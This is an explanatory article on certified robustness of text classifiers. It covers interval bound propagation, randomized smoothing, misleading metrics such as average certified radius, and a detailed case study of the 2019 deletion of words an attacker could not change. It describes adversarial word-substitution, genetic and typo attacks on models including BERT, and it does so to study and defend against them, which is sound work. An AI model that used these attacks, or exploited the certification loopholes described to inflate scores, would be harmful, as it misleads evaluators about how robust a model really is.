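# Evaluation pitfalls in certified robustness: how restricted inputs and deleted words can produce misleading guarantees

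## What a robustness certificate says and how it can mislead

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model gives the same answer on every altered version of an input within a set specified in advance. Most of the work concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as labelling an email as spam or a film review as positive. A change too slight for a human reader to care about can flip a classifier's answer, and testing against known attacks gives poor protection. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which researchers propose a defence and show that it withstands known attacks, but a stronger or better-tuned attack then weakens it. A proof that covers every attack in a stated class would end that cycle.

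An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports one from film reviews. A normally trained classifier correctly labelled a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative. When an attack program changed "found" to "discovered", the classifier labelled the review positive.

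To prove anything about such changes, an evaluator must first decide which changes count. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that substitute, insert, delete or swap words and characters. The perturbation set contains every version of a text that the evaluator assumes an attacker can produce, usually including the original. Suppose the evaluator only allows replacing "finally" with "eventually", "found" with "discovered" and "movie" with "film". The review then has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, few enough to check one by one. Real reviews are longer and have more substitutes per word. In the collection that Jia and colleagues used, the median review had 10³¹ versions and the review with the most had 10²⁷¹.

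Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly on every member of their perturbation set. With 10³¹ versions per review, nobody can measure it directly, so researchers estimate an upper and a lower bound. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because the attack may miss a version that would have fooled the model. Certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate, is a lower bound. The two can be very far apart. When Jia and colleagues trained a network on extra, randomly altered reviews, it withstood their attack on 35.2% of test reviews, but their certification method could prove robustness on only 0.3%, so the network's robust accuracy lies somewhere between those figures.

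That gap can exist even when the certification method is good. A sound method never certifies an input whose prediction can change within the set, but it need not be complete. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states that a missing certificate therefore does not imply that an input is vulnerable.

Many certificates also include a certified radius, which is the largest change to the input, measured by a stated distance, for which the proof holds. For text, the distance may be the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ (Hamming distance), or the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other (edit distance). Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, certified more than half the texts in a news collection against any change of five words, and more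 than half of a set of short film reviews against any change of two. These include changes that alter the meaning, so a radius of one word on the running example would cover replacing "worse" with "better".

### Two ways to compute a certificate

Exact checking is infeasible for large networks. The problem is NP-complete even for common simple designs, and the computation required by known methods can grow very rapidly with network size. Most work on text uses two approaches that need less computation.

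Interval bound propagation follows a range of possible values through the network. A text classifier first turns each word into a list of numbers, its word vector. For each position in that list, the method takes the lowest and highest number among the vectors of the word and its permitted substitutes. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors. The method then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each later quantity could take. For the upper limit of a weighted sum, it multiplies positive weights by upper limits and negative weights by lower ones. For a function that never decreases, it applies the function to both ends of the range. If the worst final score within the calculated limits still favours the original answer, the review has a certificate.

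The boxes are loose because they include points that don't correspond to any word. In a made-up example with two numbers per word, "found" is (0.2, 0.5), "discovered" is (0.4, 0.1), and the score for "negative" is twice the first number plus the second, minus 0.6. Both words score 0.3, which is above zero. But the box also contains the point (0.2, 0.1), which belongs to no word and scores −0.1. The method therefore gives no certificate, even though both versions of the review are correctly classified as negative. Training can reduce this looseness by penalising the worst-case bound. According to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, the method still underlies the best certified training despite being loose.

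Randomized smoothing runs an unchanged classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the majority vote. An input and a slightly changed version of it produce mostly the same noisy copies, so their votes cannot differ by much. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies this to film reviews by replacing each word at random with one from a pool of related words. Suppose each pool holds 100 words, and a word's pool shares 90 of them with its substitute's pool. If an attacker changes two words, the noisy copies of the original and altered reviews coincide with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so no answer's vote share can move by more than q = 0.19. The winner might lose that much and the runner-up gain it, so a lead above 2q, here 38 percentage points, guarantees that the prediction will not change. A vote of 75 to 25 passes because its lead is 50 points. If the attacker can change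 three words, q rises to 0.271 and the required lead to 54.2 points, so the same vote fails.

For images the noise is usually Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, added to every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the majority answer then holds within a radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With two classes this reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p₁). The argument asks which classifier, among all those that would give the winner a share p₁ at the original input, does worst after a shift of length d. The answer is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and there the winner keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ). That stays above one half exactly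 as long as d is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p₁).

The true vote shares are unknown, so the certifier estimates them from a sample and uses a conservative lower bound. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. When the majority is too slim to support any radius, the procedure abstains.

### Constancy is not correctness

Neither proof depends on whether the model's prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong, a certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong on nearby inputs. For example, a certificate that covers the swap of "worse" and "better" proves that the model would miss a change of meaning that any reader would notice.

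Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give an extreme example of this, a classifier that ignores its input and always makes the same prediction, with a fixed expectation of 0.75. With 0.75 and 0.25, the formula above gives a radius of 0.67σ for every input. Interval bound propagation has the same problem with constant classifiers. If all of a network's weights are zero, its final range has zero width, so it gets a certificate for any perturbation set.

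On a test set of 1,000 reviews, 500 of them negative, a classifier that always answers "negative" is right on 500 and has a certificate for each, so its certified accuracy is 50%. If 900 of the reviews are negative, its certified accuracy rises to 90%, even though it still ignores the text. An evaluator who counted certificates without checking labels would report 100% on both tests. Certified accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the share of the largest class. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, random guessing achieves 0.1% accuracy, so constant predictions cannot explain the 49% that Cohen and colleagues certified at radius 0.5.

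Heavy smoothing can make a classifier behave more like a constant one. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that, as the noise grows, the region of inputs that receive a given answer can shrink until it vanishes. Ye and colleagues' results on film reviews show a milder effect. With pools of at most 20 replacement words, their smoothed model classified 88.47% of unaltered reviews correctly and had a certified accuracy of 65.58%. With pools of up to 1,000, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 67.54% while certified accuracy barely changed, at 65.13%, so almost every correct answer had a certificate but far fewer answers were correct.

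A researcher has the labels and can exclude certificates for wrong answers from the count, but someone running the model on new reviews does not have them and cannot. Jia and colleagues show a review in which the attack changed 15 words. If a user submits a text like that, already altered and misclassified, it may well get a certificate that two further changes cannot undo the attacker's result.

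### Three different failures

People who call a certificate misleading may have quite different complaints in mind, and the remedies differ too.

The most serious problem is a false certificate, where the prediction can change inside the stated set. One counterexample is enough to prove a certificate false. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) observes that one counterexample can't refute a score measured under attack, because such a score already allows for some failures. Randomized smoothing also allows for some false certificates, because its guarantee has a small failure probability. If that probability is 0.1%, one false certificate in a thousand is consistent with the guarantee, but a dozen would not be.

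False certificates tend to come from a processing step that the proof left out. The proof by Cohen and colleagues, for instance, assumes the same noise strength at every input. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) smooth text by deleting words at random, at a higher rate for long texts than for short ones. An attacker who inserts words can therefore change the deletion rate, so the proof for a fixed rate no longer applies, and they derived new bounds for the varying rate. Similar errors can arise with an input filter, which removes or rewrites part of the text before noise is added, and a vote filter, which discards some noisy copies before the count. If the attacker's change can affect what the filter does, the proof has to cover the filter. Training, however, can use unsound bounds without harm if the final check is sound, and Kaulen and colleagues describe a successful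 training method that does so deliberately.

A second complaint is that the certificate is true, but for a narrower set or an easier task than the reader supposes, usually because of the choice of perturbation set. A certificate against substitutions doesn't cover insertions. Huang and colleagues note that certificates for small shifts in the word vectors typically don't cover even one edit to the actual text. A similar problem arises with images when attacker and certifier measure change differently, a mismatch that Cullen and colleagues formalize in a theorem. For example, the radius of 0.5 on ImageNet is a straight-line distance on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. Changing every one by a single brightness step out of 255, which no viewer would notice, moves the image a distance of about 1.5, three times the certified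 radius.

Certified accuracy also depends on which synonyms an attacker may substitute. Jia and colleagues reported 74.2% for their best film-review model, while Ye and colleagues reported 79.74% for the same method with a different substitution list. Some of that difference may come from training or from the sample of test reviews, but the two figures measure robustness to different substitutions in any case. A perturbation set that exempts some words can also make the task easier, because a model can obtain certificates by relying on words the attacker cannot change. Jia and colleagues deleted every word missing from their word list to prevent this.

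In the last complaint, each certificate is true for the set the reader has in mind, but the score that summarizes them is at fault. Evaluators run into this problem when they average, choose which examples to score, or report one setting out of many. A popular summary for randomized smoothing is the average certified radius, which counts wrong answers as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares two classifiers on a balanced two-class test with σ = 1. One always gives the same answer, while the other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input, so its majority vote is always correct.

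| Noisy copies per input | Average radius, constant classifier | Average radius, 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The constant classifier is wrong on half the test but wins two of the three comparisons, and beyond 200 copies it wins every time. This is because the formula never gives a vote share of 0.9 a radius above 1.28, however many copies one draws, whereas a unanimous vote yields a larger radius with every increase in the sample. Half of the constant classifier's inputs contribute nothing, but the other half contribute more as the sample grows. Certified accuracy at a stated radius would have exposed the difference. The constant classifier would have scored 50%, and the other would have scored 100% at any radius the sample can support.

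## A case from 2019: deleting the words an attacker could not change

In their 2019 study, Jia and colleagues deleted unlisted words, which an attacker could not change. They described this step only in an appendix. The deletion was a safeguard, because leaving the words in would have made the test easier by letting a model rely on them.

They tested mainly on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and also on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each SNLI pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither.

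### The substitution list

The list came from an attack that Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018. For each word, the attack takes the eight nearest words in a space of word vectors and drops any beyond a set distance. It uses a "counter-fitted" space, whose makers moved synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. Ordinary word vectors would work badly because people use "good" and "bad" in similar contexts, which puts the two words close together.

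In the paper's own illustration, "made" may become "accomplished" or "delivered" and "films" has three substitutes, while "one", "of" and "the" have none.

A second filter removes substitutes that make no sense in context. A language model estimates the probability of each candidate together with up to six words on either side. Jia and colleagues allowed a substitute only if it lowered the log-probability of that stretch of text by no more than 5. With natural logarithms, the altered stretch can be at most about 150 times less probable than the original.

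The 2018 attack changed one word at a time and recalculated the permitted substitutes after each change. One change could therefore allow or forbid another, and a word could drift from its original meaning over several steps. This makes it hard to write down the perturbation set, which a certificate requires. Jia and colleagues determined all the substitutes from the original review and allowed only one substitution per word. Each position then has its own set of options, and the perturbation set contains every combination of them.

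They also applied the language-model filter only during testing. During training, the model had to withstand every neighbour on the list, including those the filter would have blocked. They wanted to keep the model from "specializing for the particular choice of language model". With the filter on during training, the model could have learned to rely on words the filter tends to protect.

The filter raises the score noticeably. According to the instructions for Jia and colleagues' code, the best type of model should reach about 66% certified accuracy on the development reviews (those set aside for tuning) without the filter, and 72.5% on a sample of 1,000 reviews with it. Because the two figures come from different samples, the 6.5-point gap only roughly measures the filter's effect.

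### Training and results

The best film-review model was a convolutional network, which combines the vectors of adjacent words and averages the results over the whole review. Training minimised a weighted sum of two penalties, one for errors on the original review and one for the worst case that interval bound propagation could not rule out. By the end of training, the worst-case penalty had 80% of the weight.

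During training, the boxes around each word and its substitutes started small and grew to full size. Starting at full size lowered certified accuracy on the development reviews by about five points. The network also had an extra layer that transformed the word vectors before the method drew the boxes, so that training could fit a word and its substitutes into a tighter box. Without this arrangement, Jia and colleagues could not get a convolutional network above 52.2%.

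The upper bound on robust accuracy came from a genetic attack, which keeps a population of 60 altered versions of a review. In each of 40 rounds, it mixes pairs of them word by word, favouring the versions closest to fooling the model, and then changes one more word in each new version. The attack took over three hours on 1,000 reviews, while computing the certificates took five seconds.

| Test and model | Training | Unaltered accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
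|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network | Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional network | With interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Ordinary | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, bag of words | With interval bounds | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

A bag-of-words model ignores word order and adds up or averages the word vectors. For the best IMDB model, the two bounds are 0.8 points apart, or eight reviews in the sample of 1,000, so its robust accuracy on that sample is known almost exactly. In exchange, it lost eight points of accuracy on unaltered reviews. The network got only 86% of its own training reviews right, which suggests that it had trouble fitting the task under these constraints.

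### The words outside the list

The counter-fitted space contains 50,000 words. A word outside it has no neighbours, so the attacker cannot change it. Jia and colleagues point out that this strongly favours models that base their predictions on such words. They call relying on them "a valid way to achieve high certified accuracy" but "not a valid robustness strategy in general".

A made-up example shows the incentive. The review is "dull film by Varga", and its correct label is negative, which means a score below zero. The attacker may change "dull" to "slow" or "quiet". "Varga", an invented director's name, is not on the list, so it stays fixed. The words "film" and "by" add nothing to the score.

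Model A scores the review by its adjective, with weights of −2 for "dull", −0.5 for "slow" and +0.5 for "quiet". Model B relies mostly on the director's name, with weights of −3 for "Varga", −0.2 for "dull", −0.05 for "slow" and +0.05 for "quiet".

| Model and text | Score with "dull" | Score with "slow" | Score with "quiet" | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | No |
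| Model B | −3.2 | −3.05 | −2.95 | Yes |
| Model B, "Varga" deleted | −0.2 | −0.05 | +0.05 | No |

Both models classify the original review correctly, but Model A fails once the attacker writes "quiet". Model B is certified because its worst score is −2.95, even though it gives almost no weight to the reviewer's opinion. The certificate is sound, since no permitted substitution changes the answer. But Model B would also call "quiet film by Varga" negative if the reviewer meant "quiet" as praise, and that answer would be certified too.

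Training with interval bounds strongly favours Model B. A standard penalty for a negative review with score s is log(1 + eˢ), which is close to zero when s is far below zero. On the original text, Model A's penalty is 0.13 and Model B's is 0.04, so ordinary training favours Model B only slightly. If the worst case carries 80% of the weight, the penalties become 0.80 for Model A and 0.05 for Model B.

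Deleting "Varga" removes this advantage. Model A's scores don't change, but Model B's worst score rises to +0.05, so it loses its certificate. A model can now get a certificate for this review only if "dull", "slow" and "quiet" all count against the film, which is the kind of robustness to synonyms the researchers wanted.

This works only if the unlisted words are missing during training as well as testing. If they were missing only at test time, training could still produce Model B, which would then do badly on the test. Jia and colleagues' code deletes them from the training, development and test reviews. It does the same for ordinary training, so the network that scores 89% in the results table was also trained and tested without the unlisted words. The listed words evidently carry enough information to classify most reviews.

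### Why the deletion keeps the certificate valid

The deletion step is an input filter, so the certificate is valid only if the attacker cannot influence which words it deletes. An attacker limited to the listed substitutions cannot influence this.

Permitted substitutions never affect which positions in the review are deleted. The attacker cannot change a word that is not on the list, so that word is deleted from the original and from every altered version. If a word is on the list, all its substitutes are too, because they come from the same 50,000 words. Every version therefore keeps either the word or a substitute at that position.

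Every altered version therefore loses the same positions. After deletion, an altered review is always a permitted version of the shortened review. If interval bound propagation proves that the network gives the same answer on all permitted versions of the shortened review, then deleting the words and running the network gives the same answer on every permitted version of the full review. In the example, the three full versions become "dull film by", "slow film by" and "quiet film by", so a proof for these three also covers the full versions.

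This argument depends on two conditions, and the code enforces both. It looks up the permitted substitutes before deleting any words from the review, so the language-model filter still scores each candidate in its original context. It also stops with an error if it finds a substitute that it would have deleted, which could happen if a listed word had no vector in the separate set of word vectors that the network uses.

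The argument fails for changes outside the list. If an attacker misspells "dull" as "dulll" and the misspelling is not among the 50,000 words, the code deletes it, and Model A's score goes from −2 to 0. The certificate is not false, because it never covered misspellings, but the safeguard lets such an attacker easily erase words. Inserting unlisted words, however, has no effect on the model.

### How far the safeguard reached

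Jia and colleagues found that 24,389 of the 50,000 listed words have no substitutes. The code keeps these words in the review even though the attacker cannot change them. If "Varga" had been one of them, Model B would have kept its certificate.

That figure counts entries in a list, so a rare word counts as much as a common one. The number of versions per review is a better guide to how much of the text stays fixed. A word can take at most nine forms (itself and eight neighbours), so a review with 10³¹ versions, the median, must contain at least 33 words that the attacker can change. If each of these had just one substitute, there would be about 103 of them, since 2¹⁰³ is roughly 10³¹. In a 250-word review with that many versions, the attacker therefore cannot change between 147 and 217 of the words. Many of these will be words like "of" and "the", which carry little information about a film,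 and the code deletes some of the others. But the rest could include a few informative words.

The language-model filter adds to the words an attacker cannot change, because it may remove all of a word's listed neighbours in a given context. Training without the filter helps here, since the model cannot learn in advance which words the filter will leave without neighbours. But the model can still learn which listed words never have neighbours, because these are the same in training and testing.

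Jia and colleagues' analysis of the remaining errors doesn't show whether this happened. The genetic attack either fooled the model trained with interval bounds by changing a couple of words or failed, whereas it had often needed many changes to fool an ordinary model. This pattern could come from a model that treats synonyms alike or from one that takes most of its evidence from fixed words. The fall in accuracy from 89% to 81% is some evidence against heavy reliance on fixed words, because a model that could identify the sentiment from those words should have lost little accuracy.

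The safeguard was weaker still on SNLI. Jia and colleagues followed the 2018 attack in allowing changes to the hypothesis only, so the whole premise is fixed. This is less of a concern than unchangeable words in the hypothesis, since nobody can tell from the premise alone whether an unseen hypothesis follows from it. The appendix describes the restriction to listed words for IMDB only, and the SNLI part of Jia and colleagues' code doesn't apply it. That code deletes only words that lack a pre-trained vector, and the file of vectors has about 2.2 million entries. An unlisted word in a hypothesis will therefore usually stay in, where the model can use it but the attacker cannot change it. The 72.7% certified accuracy on SNLI was thus measured without the restriction that Jia and colleagues thought necessary for IMDB's film reviews.

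### The missing comparison

There seems to be no published figure for how much higher the IMDB score would have been with the unlisted words left in. The paper reports no such run, and the code has no option for one. The instructions link to an online worksheet meant to contain all the paper's experiments, so an unreported comparison may exist there.

The effect could be small because Jia and colleagues put reviews of the same film into the same part of the data, so a model gains little by memorising titles or characters' names. The names of directors or actors with several films could still help it. The effect could also be large if the unlisted words include ratings such as "2/10", which reveal the answer, but the appendix does not identify the unlisted words. The researchers explain there why they deleted these words but report no measurement, so it isn't clear whether they had seen a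 model exploit such words or only expected one to.

The case therefore shows only that the incentive exists, which follows from the training objective, and that the people who built one of the first certified text classifiers thought it serious enough to act on. It can't show that the shortcut inflated any published score, or how often evaluators are misled by it. If anything, the IMDB result is an example of researchers avoiding the problem.

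The experiment would be easy to run. One line of the code restricts the vocabulary to the words of the counter-fitted space. Someone could remove that restriction, retrain the network and certify it on the full reviews, then test the same network again with the unlisted words deleted. In the example, Model B passes the first test and fails the second. Over a whole collection, the drop between the two tests would measure how far the certificates depend on words that the attacker cannot change.

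### Whether later studies kept the safeguard

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues worked on the same problem in parallel and presented their results at the same conference, in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019). They took synonyms from a paraphrase database and allowed up to three substitutions in single sentences from film reviews. In their main text, they do not mention deleting words that have no synonyms.

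Their attacker had few options. No test sentence allowed more than 49 different single-word changes, or 5,136 versions with up to three changes, so they could check every version by brute force. An ordinarily trained model classified 84.8% of the unaltered sentences correctly, and 69.8% of sentences correctly in every version. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues let the attacker replace up to three letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, which allowed up to 1.4 million versions of a sentence. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 10.3%, though this model read letters instead of words, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a score of 69.8% without special training suggests that the synonym test was fairly easy, and some of those correct answers may have depended on words that had no synonyms. Training with interval bounds raised the score from 69.8% to 76.5%, a much smaller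 gain than on IMDB.

In 2020, Ye and colleagues made their own synonym list and let the attacker change all the words that have synonyms at the same time. Their paper does not describe deleting any words either. They build the pool of replacements for a word by following chains of synonyms, so a word without synonyms, such as "Varga", has a pool that contains only itself and would appear in every noisy copy of the review. It would also not weaken the certificate, because the proof multiplies together the overlaps between each word's pool and its synonyms' pools, and for "Varga" the overlap is 100%.

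Such a word can let a certificate cover several more changeable words. Suppose again that the pools of each changeable word and its substitute overlap by 90%. Ye and colleagues drew 5,000 copies and accepted a 1% chance of error, which adds 4.6 percentage points to the lead a certificate requires. With a vote of 75 to 25, the certificate can cover two changeable words, but if a fixed word makes the vote unanimous, the certificate can cover six.

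Ye and colleagues did not report whether they kept the deletion step when they ran the 2019 method with their own list, so we cannot tell from the paper whether a missing deletion step explains any of the gap between their 79.74% and the original 74.2%. They did recognise a related weakness, that an attacker may use words not on the list, and left it for future work. As a first attempt, they suggested adding a symbol for unknown words to every word's synonym set. This would also deal with Model B, because the attacker could replace "Varga" with the unknown symbol, and if that symbol carries no weight, the worst score is again +0.05.

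Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the more basic objection that the earlier certified defences unrealistically assume the defender knows how the attacker will choose synonyms. They used random masking instead, which hides some of the words in each noisy copy and needs no synonym list. A certificate against any change of one word has to cover a change to "Varga", so a model cannot get one by relying on that name alone. However, these certificates hold only if the attacker changes no more than a few words, whereas those of Jia and colleagues hold even if the attacker replaces every word that has a permitted substitute.

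## Experiments with smaller vocabularies and merged synonyms

If a model represents a word and its substitutes identically, it gives the same answer whichever one the attacker picks. The 2019 film-review study hid unlisted words from its model, and other researchers have gone further by giving different words the same representation. Their experiments measure how much accuracy falls as a result and, less reliably, what information the model loses.

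Jia and colleagues considered the most thorough version, in which a word and all its substitutes share one symbol. Because substitutes have substitutes of their own, words with opposite meanings can end up sharing a symbol. In a made-up chain, "good" leads to "decent", then "passable", "mediocre" and finally "bad". When they followed every chain in their list of 50,000 words, 19,122 words fell into a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words had no substitutes, which left only 6,489 in smaller groups. A classifier using these symbols would withstand every listed substitution, but it could not distinguish "a good film" from "a bad film".

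They rejected the idea because it loses so much information. The chains also limit what any other method can certify with this list. If a classifier answers differently for "a good film" and "a bad film", its answer must change at some link in the chain between them. At least one of the two texts at that link then has a permitted substitution that flips the prediction, so no sound method can certify it. Certificates may cover most of the reviews that people write, but they can't cover every possible text unless the classifier gives "a good film" and "a bad film" the same answer.

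### Grouping words by shared typos

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to spelling in *Robust Encodings*. Their attacker may make one typo in each word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or swapping two neighbouring letters, but must leave the first and last letters alone. Even the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions under these rules.

An encoder replaces each word with a symbol for its group before the text reaches the classifier. Jones and colleagues took 100,000 common English words and linked any two that share a possible typo. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both be mistyped as "aut". Their first encoder gives the same symbol to all words connected by a chain of these links, while their second splits some of these groups into smaller ones. Both encoders give a typo the symbol of the most frequent word it could have come from.

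Most sentences have only a few possible encodings, so running the classifier on each one gave the exact robust accuracy. With the second encoder, on average 46% of test examples had the same encoding for all their versions.

To decide which chains to split, they balanced stability and fidelity. Stability is better when a word's typos lead to fewer different symbols. Fidelity measures lost information. To calculate it, they represent each word as a separate direction in space and each symbol as the average of its words, weighted by frequency. The loss is the squared distance between a word and its symbol, again weighted by frequency. For two words with frequencies p and q, the loss is 2pq/(p + q). Merging two words that each make up 1% of all text gives a loss of 0.01. Merging one of them with a word that makes up 0.001% gives a loss of about 0.00002, because the classifier will treat the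 symbol as the common word and make errors only on the rare one.

Fidelity doesn't take labels into account. "Dire" and "date" can both turn into "dare", and if they shared a symbol, fidelity would hardly fall because "dire" is rare. But a review that called a film dire would lose the word that expressed its verdict. Accuracy on real tasks reflects this loss better, and Jones and colleagues measured it on six language tasks with BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model.

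| System | Unaltered accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% | At most 6.6% |
| BERT, whole chains merged | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| BERT, some chains split | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

One failure is not visible in the averages. On RTE, where the model decides whether or not one sentence follows from another, robust accuracy was 46.6% with whole chains merged and 49.8% with some split. Always giving the more common of the two answers would score at least 50%.

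The rule about first and last letters also makes the task easier, because two words can share a typo only if they begin and end with the same letters. No group mixes "good" with "food", for example. The rule comes from psychological studies of how people read jumbled words, but a real attacker doesn't have to follow it. Jones and colleagues give "th movie as miserable" as an example of a text outside their perturbation set.

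Merging reduces accuracy much less when the attacker can only reorder a word's inner letters, because the first letter, the last letter and the sorted letters in between are still enough to identify most words. Accuracy in that test was 81.4% both with and without an attacker.

### Handling words the model does not know

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tried to correct typos with a word recogniser. It uses a word's first letter, last letter and unordered inner letters, together with the rest of the sentence, to predict the intended word from a vocabulary of 10,000. They compared three ways of handling words that the recogniser labels unknown: leaving the word as typed, replacing it with the neutral word "a", or using a second recogniser with a vocabulary of 78,470 words.

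Pruthi and colleagues built on a recogniser whose designers had attacked and scored it only on words in its training vocabulary. Pruthi and colleagues point out that a system tested this way could score 100% by learning a few chosen words and ignoring all the others. Exempting unlisted words from attack creates a similar loophole for a classifier.

They also measured what they call sensitivity by misspelling one word of a sentence in every permitted way, then dividing the number of different inputs that reached the classifier by the number of misspellings. The table shows their results for BERT on short film reviews.

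| Response to unknown words | Words recognised wrongly | Sensitivity | Unaltered accuracy | Accuracy after one edit | Accuracy after two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass through | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Without a recogniser, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8% after one edit and 24.6% after two. The neutral word gave the best protection despite producing the most recognition errors, because it left the attacker with the fewest inputs to choose from. None of these figures is a guarantee. When Jones and colleagues trained the same kind of recogniser for their six tasks and allowed a typo in every word, average accuracy fell to 35.3%.

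Replacing unknown words with a neutral word lowers accuracy by only two points on unaltered film reviews. The loss is larger when the model has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. On 200 examples of that task, accuracy without an attack dropped from 89% to 84%, partly because the recogniser had replaced correctly spelled names with "a". Names that are little help in judging whether a film is good can be essential for telling two news stories apart, so the accuracy lost by hiding unknown words depends on the task.

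### Shared codes and closer word vectors

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, merged synonyms without merging whole chains of them. Their method goes through the dictionary from the most common word to the rarest. It gives each uncoded word the code of its nearest coded synonym, or makes the word its own code if no synonym has one. It then gives the same code to the word's uncoded synonyms. Codes never change once assigned, so two groups stay separate even if a word in one is a synonym of a word in the other. Because some synonyms then have different codes, the method can't guarantee robustness.

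However, it did well against attacks. On IMDB, a convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.7% to 86.8%, but its accuracy under the most damaging of three attacks rose from 4.4% to 66.4%. BERT lost 2.8 points on unaltered reviews and kept 89.3% accuracy under all three attacks. For each model, the researchers attacked 200 texts that it had already classified correctly, which may inflate the scores under attack.

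Wang, Jin and colleagues recognised that shared codes could erase fine distinctions. To test whether this mattered, they replaced 10% of the words in news articles with arbitrary words, and an ordinary network's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. This is weak evidence because a random replacement usually misses the few words that decide the answer, whereas a bad merger affects every text that contains the merged words. Sorting news by topic also depends much less on words like "good" and "bad" than judging a film review does. The small loss of accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews is more convincing. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) nevertheless calls fixed codes "too restrictive" when test texts differ a lot from the training texts, and proposes random synonym substitution instead.

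*Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) kept every word distinct but trained the word vectors so that synonyms moved closer together, which shrinks the boxes used in interval bound propagation. In the earlier made-up example, the box around "found" and "discovered" was too loose for a certificate. If training moves the words to (0.28, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.28), the worst point in the box is (0.28, 0.28). It scores 2 × 0.28 + 0.28 − 0.6 = 0.24, which is enough for a certificate.

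Combined with interval-bound training, this raised certified accuracy on IMDB from 76.73% to 84.78%. The training also pushes random pairs of words apart until they reach a set distance, so that unrelated words don't end up with similar vectors too. Wang, Yang and colleagues varied that distance to see how much meaning the vectors lost. A small distance gave tight bounds but sharply reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews. The model could tell words apart again when the distance was large, but the boxes grew and certified accuracy fell.

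In another test, some of each word's synonyms were hidden during training, but certification covered the full list. Certified accuracy dropped quickly with interval-bound training alone, but was relatively stable with the new vectors and ordinary training. The vectors therefore seem to help with substitutions outside the training list too.

These researchers dropped the 2019 deletion step because it left some short Yelp reviews with no words. They kept every word that had a pre-trained vector, which made the vocabulary much larger. Their appendix reports IMDB results with and without the deletion step, providing the comparison missing from the 2019 paper, but for a later implementation of its method.

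| Training | Certified accuracy, unlisted words deleted | Certified accuracy, larger vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 76.16% | 76.73% |
| New vectors, ordinary training | 69.54% | 72.37% |
| New vectors and interval bounds | 82.40% | 84.78% |

All three scores rise when the model can see words that the attacker can't change, as expected given the incentive. The increases range from 0.6 points, for interval bounds alone, to 2.8 points, or about 700 of IMDB's 25,000 test reviews. Some of this may be legitimate, since the extra words also carry information about the film, and the appendix doesn't give accuracy on unaltered reviews for each vocabulary. The researchers also didn't take a network trained with the larger vocabulary and retest it with the unlisted words removed. On this evidence, leaving the words in inflates the IMDB score by a few points at most, but a model could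 rely on them more heavily than the scores suggest.

### Certificates that cover a changed label

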